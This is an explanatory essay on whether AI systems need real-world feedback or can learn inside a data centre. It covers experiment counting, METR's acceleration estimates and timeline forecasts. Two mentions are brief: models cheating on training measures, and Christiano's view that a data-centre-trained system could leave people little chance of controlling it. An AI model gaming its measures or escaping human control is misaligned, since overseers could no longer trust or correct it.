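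A computational physicist who blogs as titotal took the apple seriously. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, so two apples should pull on each other too. For apples of 0.1 kg held half a metre apart, the force is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

With no other forces acting, each apple would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A webcam can't detect this, and the slightest breeze would hide it. The video shows only two apples falling side by side, which would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship. To measure the pull between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

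titotal illustrated the post with one picture of an apple and one of grass, and invited readers to think about how a superintelligence could derive relativity from them. Both were computer graphics, made by programs that contained no theory of gravity of this kind. A learner that studied them perfectly would at best have discovered the rules of the graphics software.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be one of the candidates, perhaps not the leading one, and titotal doesn't refute that. A mathematician could write down the equations without seeing an apple, but someone who wants to use a theory has to know that it is true, and that requires relevant observations. titotal also accepts that an AI system could have deduced the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments. No real system would start from two pictures, since language models are trained on physics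 textbooks.

A related argument is that practice is only one way to find out how an environment works, and that measurements or books could provide the same knowledge. If a learner already knows exactly how its environment works and what it wants to achieve, it can calculate which actions will succeed, and trying them out adds nothing. For example, someone who has just heard the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game.

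Even a perfect simulator can't predict a game on an unfamiliar pinball machine, because every table has its own worn bumpers and slight bumps. A human player may need thousands of games to learn them. An AI system might need only a few, or none if it could scan the table with a precise enough instrument. Either way, the information about that table has to come from the table itself. Reed is therefore right that a learner needs some source of facts about the task, but wrong if he means that it must always practise on the real task.

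### Counting the experiments

Suppose a scientist has a list of possible explanations, of which exactly one is true, and can run experiments that answer yes or no. With *k* experiments there are 2ᵏ possible series of answers. Two explanations that predict the same series remain impossible to tell apart, so the experiments can separate at most

2ᵏ explanations

Twenty experiments with two possible outcomes each can separate about a million possible answers, and separating a billion takes at least 30. Doubling the list of answers adds only one experiment, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed. But at least one is needed unless existing knowledge has already narrowed the list to a single answer.

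Twenty is enough only if every experiment splits the remaining possibilities in half. If the chance of a yes is *p*, an experiment provides on average

*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits

An experiment that is equally likely to succeed or fail provides 1 bit of information. One that succeeds only 10% of the time, as new drugs do in clinical trials, provides 0.47 bits on average. Twenty of these provide about 9.4 bits, enough to distinguish between roughly 670 equally likely explanations, whereas twenty experiments with even odds could distinguish between about a million. A cleverer scientist can do better by choosing experiments whose results are harder to predict.

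Experiments that measure more than a yes or no can provide much more information. One photograph may contain millions of bits, which is why Yudkowsky expects an AI to learn so much from a webcam. But the bits have to be relevant. As titotal remarks, an expensive camera is no better than a cheap one in a dark room with the lens cap on.

The time that experiments take can matter more than their number. Say the kettle company has 1,048,576 recipes for plastic, ordered from weakest to strongest, and wants the weakest one that will hold a handle on for three years. If it tests one recipe at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, it needs 20 tests and 60 years. If it makes 1,023 test kettles at once, it can divide the recipes into 1,024 groups and find the right group in three years. A second round of the same size finds the recipe, so the search takes six years but uses about a hundred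 times as many kettles.

Whichever recipes the company chooses, it has to wait at least three years for the answer. To go faster, it would need a different kind of test, such as ageing the plastic in an oven. It would then have to know that a month in the oven does the same damage as three years in a kitchen, which somebody must have checked against old plastic.

### What slows down a country of geniuses?

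Amodei has thought about these delays more than most people who expect rapid progress. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) imagines millions of copies of an AI system cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what would limit them. Extra intelligence adds little where something else is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

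Time is often scarce, because cells grow and animals age at their own speed, and one experiment may depend on the result of another. Sometimes data is scarce. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner. He also lists chaotic systems, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials as limits.

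Amodei expects clever systems to find ways round many of these limits eventually, such as by inventing a test on cells that might replace a slow test on animals. He estimates that a larger supply of talented researchers could speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold. One of his reasons is the history of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that came from a bacterial defence system. Scientists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Some of that delay was time spent working out the idea, which AI in a data centre could have shortened.

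However, Amodei's geniuses control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run, and he explicitly rejects the idea that AI is only a tool for analysing existing data. His essay also assumes that the system is already brilliant in almost every field, whereas Reed asks how it would become so. They therefore disagree less about experiments than about what an AI system could learn before it runs any.

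*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky (EY), puts much more weight on trial and error than he does. Yudkowsky had described an AI system that designs microscopic machines from existing knowledge and gets them to work without a long series of failures. *Contra EY* looks at how long people have taken to develop new technologies. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production came 23 years later. Vaccines based on messenger RNA took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis to mass manufacture. Projects that seem fast have usually built on decades of earlier work. *Contra EY* concludes that even a superintelligence would need human hands for at least 30 years.

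That number is hard to defend. As a commenter on the post pointed out, some technologies advanced slowly because few people were working on them or because other technologies weren't ready. The history doesn't separate those years from the years that experiments took. *Contra EY* also relied on the limits of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 could not predict how a protein binds to other molecules, but by 2024 AlphaFold 3 could.

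AlphaFold is a good example for both sides. As Yudkowsky would expect, it found patterns in existing data that people had failed to find for decades. But that data consisted of protein structures that scientists had determined one by one in laboratories over the same decades.

Most of the knowledge needed for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was already in place, so most of the development time went to testing. According to *Contra EY*, the company made its first batch 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Trials in people then took most of the rest of 2020. A perfect designer could have saved some of the 45 days, but nobody would have known that the vaccine worked until enough volunteers had been exposed to the virus.

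### Could a fast learner catch up after its release?

An AI system might not need to know everything before it leaves the data centre. If it could learn on the job much faster than people do, it could pick up the missing facts in its first days of work. Researchers call this ability *continual learning*. Reed asks how automated researchers could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on, and notes that evolution had such a range.

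Patel suggests several tests that need nothing from outside the data centre. Researchers could measure how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen, which people do well and current models do badly. They could also give it only texts written before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity. titotal's argument applies to this second test. The system could propose relativity from those texts, but it would have little reason to prefer it to Newton's theory, because the observations that confirmed relativity came much later.

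The idea behind that test is still good, because old records contain real problems with known answers that researchers can hide from the learner. Researchers can score economists' forecasts of trials and predictions of the weather in this way. They can therefore judge a learning method on many real problems without running anything new. But the records favour problems that somebody measured, and they show what happened after the choices people made, not what would have happened if a learner had chosen differently. Video games let a learner choose freely, but they give quick and clear results. A system that learns a game in ten minutes may be unable to work out what to do when a café loses its lunch customers over several months.

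Generalist's latest robot model can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, which is some support for the fast-learner view. But it learns quickly because Generalist had already trained it on a huge collection of real-world recordings.

Many copies can also learn at once. If 1,000 copies each ran a shop and shared what they learned, they would collect almost three years of experience in a single day. They could soon know a lot about how customers react to prices, but not whether those customers come back next year. They would also probably learn less from the thousandth shop than from the tenth. So Reed may be right that broad ability requires deployment but wrong about how long that has to take. For work with quick results, a good enough learner might need only weeks.

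### Does AI research have its own feedback loop?

AI research is itself a skill, and AI systems can practise much of it without leaving the data centre. Developers hide some text from a model during training and then measure how well it predicts that text. The usual score, called the loss, is

average of log₂(1/*P*)

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3. If a new training method raises the probability to 1/4, the loss falls to 2. An AI researcher can change the method, train a small model, read the score and try again, with no customer involved.

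Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, compares AI research to the mathematics that AI has recently mastered. He thinks AI research suits AI even better, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works. An AI system that tried thousands of ideas could be very useful to them without any deep new theory.

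An AI working inside a data centre can test whether a method predicts text better or uses less computing, but it can't fully test whether the finished model can do a particular job. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel answers that general improvements show up on many different measures at once. Checking many measures does make cheating harder, but they could all leave out the same thing, such as what happens when real customers complain.

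Patel also studied where better training data comes from. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Reed had cited similar findings as a reason to doubt that clever algorithms will be enough. But Patel found that the data had improved mainly because researchers had got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. People could do this with expertise in machine learning and no special knowledge of law or medicine, so an AI presumably could too. Filtering makes better use of what people have written, but it can't add facts that nobody has recorded.

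METR has estimated how far this loop has sped up, after spending 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 looking at internal data and interviewing staff. Its main estimate is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

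People still direct the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. Staff who used the company's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is far more than the increase in the speed of progress. They may have been too generous. Another possibility is that something else holds the work up. If researchers spent half their time waiting for training runs that AI didn't shorten, working 12 times as fast for the other half would speed up the whole by a factor of only

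1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessment describes as the most informative.

The acceleration is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, which Reed never denied. He predicted that scores would rise inside the data centre, and Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A direct test of Reed's argument would be to give the fastest-improving models work that their developers had neither trained nor tested them on. If they ran the café in Stockholm much better than older models did, with no extra practice in business, Reed would have to explain where the skill came from.

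## How long is the gap expected to last?

If Reed is right that AI has to learn from the outside world, it still matters whether that takes ten weeks or ten years. Simulations fall short of real feedback for four reasons: AI developers can't get some of the information that exists, nobody records some of what happens, some information won't exist until people act, and some processes take a long time however much anyone knows. These parts of the gap will close at different speeds, and one may never close completely.

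### Records that AI developers can't see

This part of the gap could close fastest, because the kettle company already has the sales figures, complaints and failed designs, and an AI company only needs to agree on terms with the kettle company to use them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a start-up called Noeri that has raised $110 million to build models on the private data of separate organisations. Noeri wants to build many small models, each suited to one place, group of people or problem, that keep learning after release.

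The kettle company might prefer such a model to sharing its records with a large AI company, because the AI company's next model could help rivals avoid the same failed designs. But if every company keeps its model to itself, each closes the gap only for itself.

Managers may also need their employees' consent. Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport, says a large European logistics company told him it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees (quoted in thezvi's *AI #193*). This is one anecdote, but workers who fear being replaced have good reason to object to a data agreement.

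### Events that nobody records

Sensors and robots can record more of what happens in the world. Meta has published details of Tactus, a glove with sensors built into the fabric, which Clark says records touch and hand position while people handle objects. A year earlier, Rodney Brooks had argued that engineers had no established way to capture touch. If gloves like this become cheap, the data could build up quickly. Generalist, for example, nearly doubled its collection of recordings in five months.

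However, a sensor can't record the past. If the kettle company buys sensor gloves today, it will soon know how its workers fit lids, but not how they coped with a bad batch of plastic in 2019. To get ten years of records on how a machine wears out, it has to wait ten years or find older machines to examine. The company also has to know what to measure.

### Information that appears only when people act

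Nobody can buy or record shoppers' reactions to a kettle that doesn't exist. Deployment produces this information, and how fast it arrives depends partly on how much harm a mistake can do, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He has found that AI tools that research a question and write a report are more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a bad purchase costs money. Developers can therefore let millions of people try a report writer and learn from the complaints, but must be more careful with an agent that spends its users' money or treats patients.

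This part of the gap reopens with every new product, policy or fashion, but the amount of feedback needed each time can shrink. A company with good records of similar launches might learn enough from one week in ten shops, when it once needed a whole season in a hundred shops.

### Processes that take time

Suppose the kettle company is developing a coating that limescale won't stick to. Each attempt takes 15 months to design. Testing it takes another ten months of boiling hard water, because limescale builds up slowly. One coating in four works, so the company can expect to need four attempts, which would take 100 months, 60 for design and 40 for testing.

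If AI does the thinking *s* times as fast, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/*s*)

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that each automated AI researcher will do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a human one. With *s* = 50, the coating would be ready 2.4 times as fast. With unlimited thinking speed, it would be ready 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4), because the company would still have to boil water for 40 months.

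But AI may also think better, so that fewer coatings fail. If the thinking takes no time at all, the results are:

| Share of coatings that work | Expected attempts | Months of waiting | Times faster than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A simulator that screens out bad coatings could therefore save more time than a faster designer. Even if the designer never failed, the company would spend ten months testing each coating, until it had seen enough successes to stop testing.

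The company could also test four coatings at once. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The company would then need about 1.5 rounds of tests on average and would test about six coatings instead of four. The programme would be 6.8 times as fast as the original without any improvement in the designs. But if all four coatings fail for the same reason, such as a common detergent that strips them off, testing them together saves no time.

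Harder water might shorten each test to five months. If it affects coatings in the same way, that would halve the months of waiting in the table and double the speed-ups in its last column.

Institutional delays are different because people can choose to shorten them, whereas no change in the rules makes limescale build up faster. An office that takes six months to approve a new coating could hire more staff or use AI to read the applications. How much of that delay is worth keeping depends on how many dangerous coatings the review catches.

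### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of AI progress rarely address this question directly. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that people use "timelines" to mean very different things, including the time until someone builds an AI with certain abilities and the time until AI affects the physical world. Most of the forecasts that drew attention in November 2026 are about abilities.

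The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, uses two milestones defined in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A *superhuman AI researcher* exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

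Patel published his own forecast three days later. He also interviewed Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He then brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

| Forecaster, November 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
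|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10th | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10th | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, 13th | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel, 13th | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano, 16th | Superintelligence | About a one-in-three chance within a year |
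| Kokotajlo, 27th | AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27th | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27th | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The dates make the disagreement look larger than it is. Erdil's 2040 is for full automation, which includes plumbing and nursing as well as office work, so it isn't directly comparable to the AI Futures Project's 2027. When Erdil and Kokotajlo gave odds on the same event, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%.

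The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027.

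One forecast moved by three years after a single report, so the exact year could easily change again, though recent revisions mostly point towards earlier dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. That spring, Kokotajlo moved his median for a related milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, they calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

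Naam thinks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Benchmark tasks have to be ones a program can mark, so they tend to be tidier than the problems people meet at work. Records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and Naam finds that the difference grew between June and October.

Naam is right that real work is harder than the benchmarks, but agents are improving quickly at real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents are still far from replacing a research team. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that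 serve OpenAI's models.

### Would such an AI need less real feedback?

An AI system could match every expert and still need a month in a new job to do it well, as most experts do. Hardly anyone publishes forecasts of how much real-world experience AI systems will need, such as how many weeks one will have to spend running an unfamiliar café in 2030 before it does as well as an experienced manager. The closest thing to a trend comes from robotics, where Generalist used about an hour of robot data per task in April 2026 and five minutes in August. However, the later tasks were different, and the robots failed more often.

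Kokotajlo comes closest to a direct answer. He expects the inefficient way today's models learn from data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI automates AI research, leaving systems that learn fast from all kinds of experience. His forecast implies that AI will need less feedback, but still some, because even a fast learner needs experience to learn from.

Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind about when the gap will close and where the breakthrough will come from. thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes his earlier complaint that language models don't improve with practice as a human employee would, and that users can't give them high-level feedback. At the time, he expected superintelligence to come from wide deployment. In late November 2026, Patel still held that today's models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and said that they are worse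 than people at almost everything. But he now expects automated researchers to fix this inside the data centre, by making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Deployment is therefore much less important in Patel's account of how AI becomes a good learner, though it may be just as important for what the learner then has to find out. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, he also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as exist now. Those could replace a lot of early practice, but engineers who have never seen how a café handles returns will have to get that information from somewhere.

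Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with or controlling it. This could happen even if the gap remains, because a system could be far better than people at software, strategy and persuasion and still know nothing about a particular café's customers. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so it might learn about those customers quickly.

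Erdil doubts that AI systems can improve themselves for long with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. If he is right, AI companies will need a growing supply of real observations well into the 2030s. He still expects a lot of progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the AI beat those games without ever having practised them, that would be strong evidence that the need for practice is falling.

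Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the companies in this race are using the wrong kind of model. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models that ignore unpredictable details. His example is a pen standing upright on a fingertip. Even a small child knows it will fall, but nobody can say in which direction, so a model shouldn't try to predict the direction.

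IBM's *Beyond language* reports LeCun's view that the project starts with basic research and could take years to reach commercial use. Kurir's *Pametniji od pacova* reports a more hopeful date, with a first use in industry possible in 2027. These can both be true, since a trial in one factory could come years before a product that works in any factory. Success would mean that robots need less practice with pens, lids and cables. But a robot would still have to look at which way an object is falling when the direction matters, for example because there is a cup of coffee on one side.

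In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider how far AI could go if physics were the only limit. They start from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations, and assume that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹. On those figures, software could become 100,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. They think that better data and methods than the brain's could multiply that gain by a further 10⁴ to 10¹², for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷. They settle on about 10¹³.

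Forethought calls this a rough note and deliberately leaves out human constraints. The estimate measures computing, not observations. A learner that uses its computing better will get more out of the records it has, but it won't learn what a supplier charges for a part if nobody has asked. In the coating example, thinking 1,000 times as fast makes the programme about 2.5 times as fast, and thinking 10¹³ times as fast improves on that by only a fraction of a per cent. Forethought also estimates that building more chips on Earth could multiply computing by roughly another 10⁵, but people or robots would have to build the factories and a vast number of solar panels.

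Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities advance quickly, because people first have to turn those abilities into products and then reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The big gains came after owners had redesigned whole buildings, which took decades.

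Dean Ball of OpenAI says in thezvi's collection that he still sometimes meets Fortune 100 companies that don't use coding agents at all, a sign that adoption is slow. But Noahpinion cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines to argue that once a technology is useful enough to adopt, its local effect is rapid and soon complete. Both can be true if each factory changes quickly but factories start in different decades.

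Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more than it delays developers' learning. A developer might learn most of what there is to know about how cafés work from a few hundred willing owners, and will learn very little from the last café to adopt AI. Where mistakes are dangerous, however, even the first few hundred users will be hard to find. For example, a hospital that wants evidence before it lets an AI system choose treatments has to wait for another hospital to try it first.
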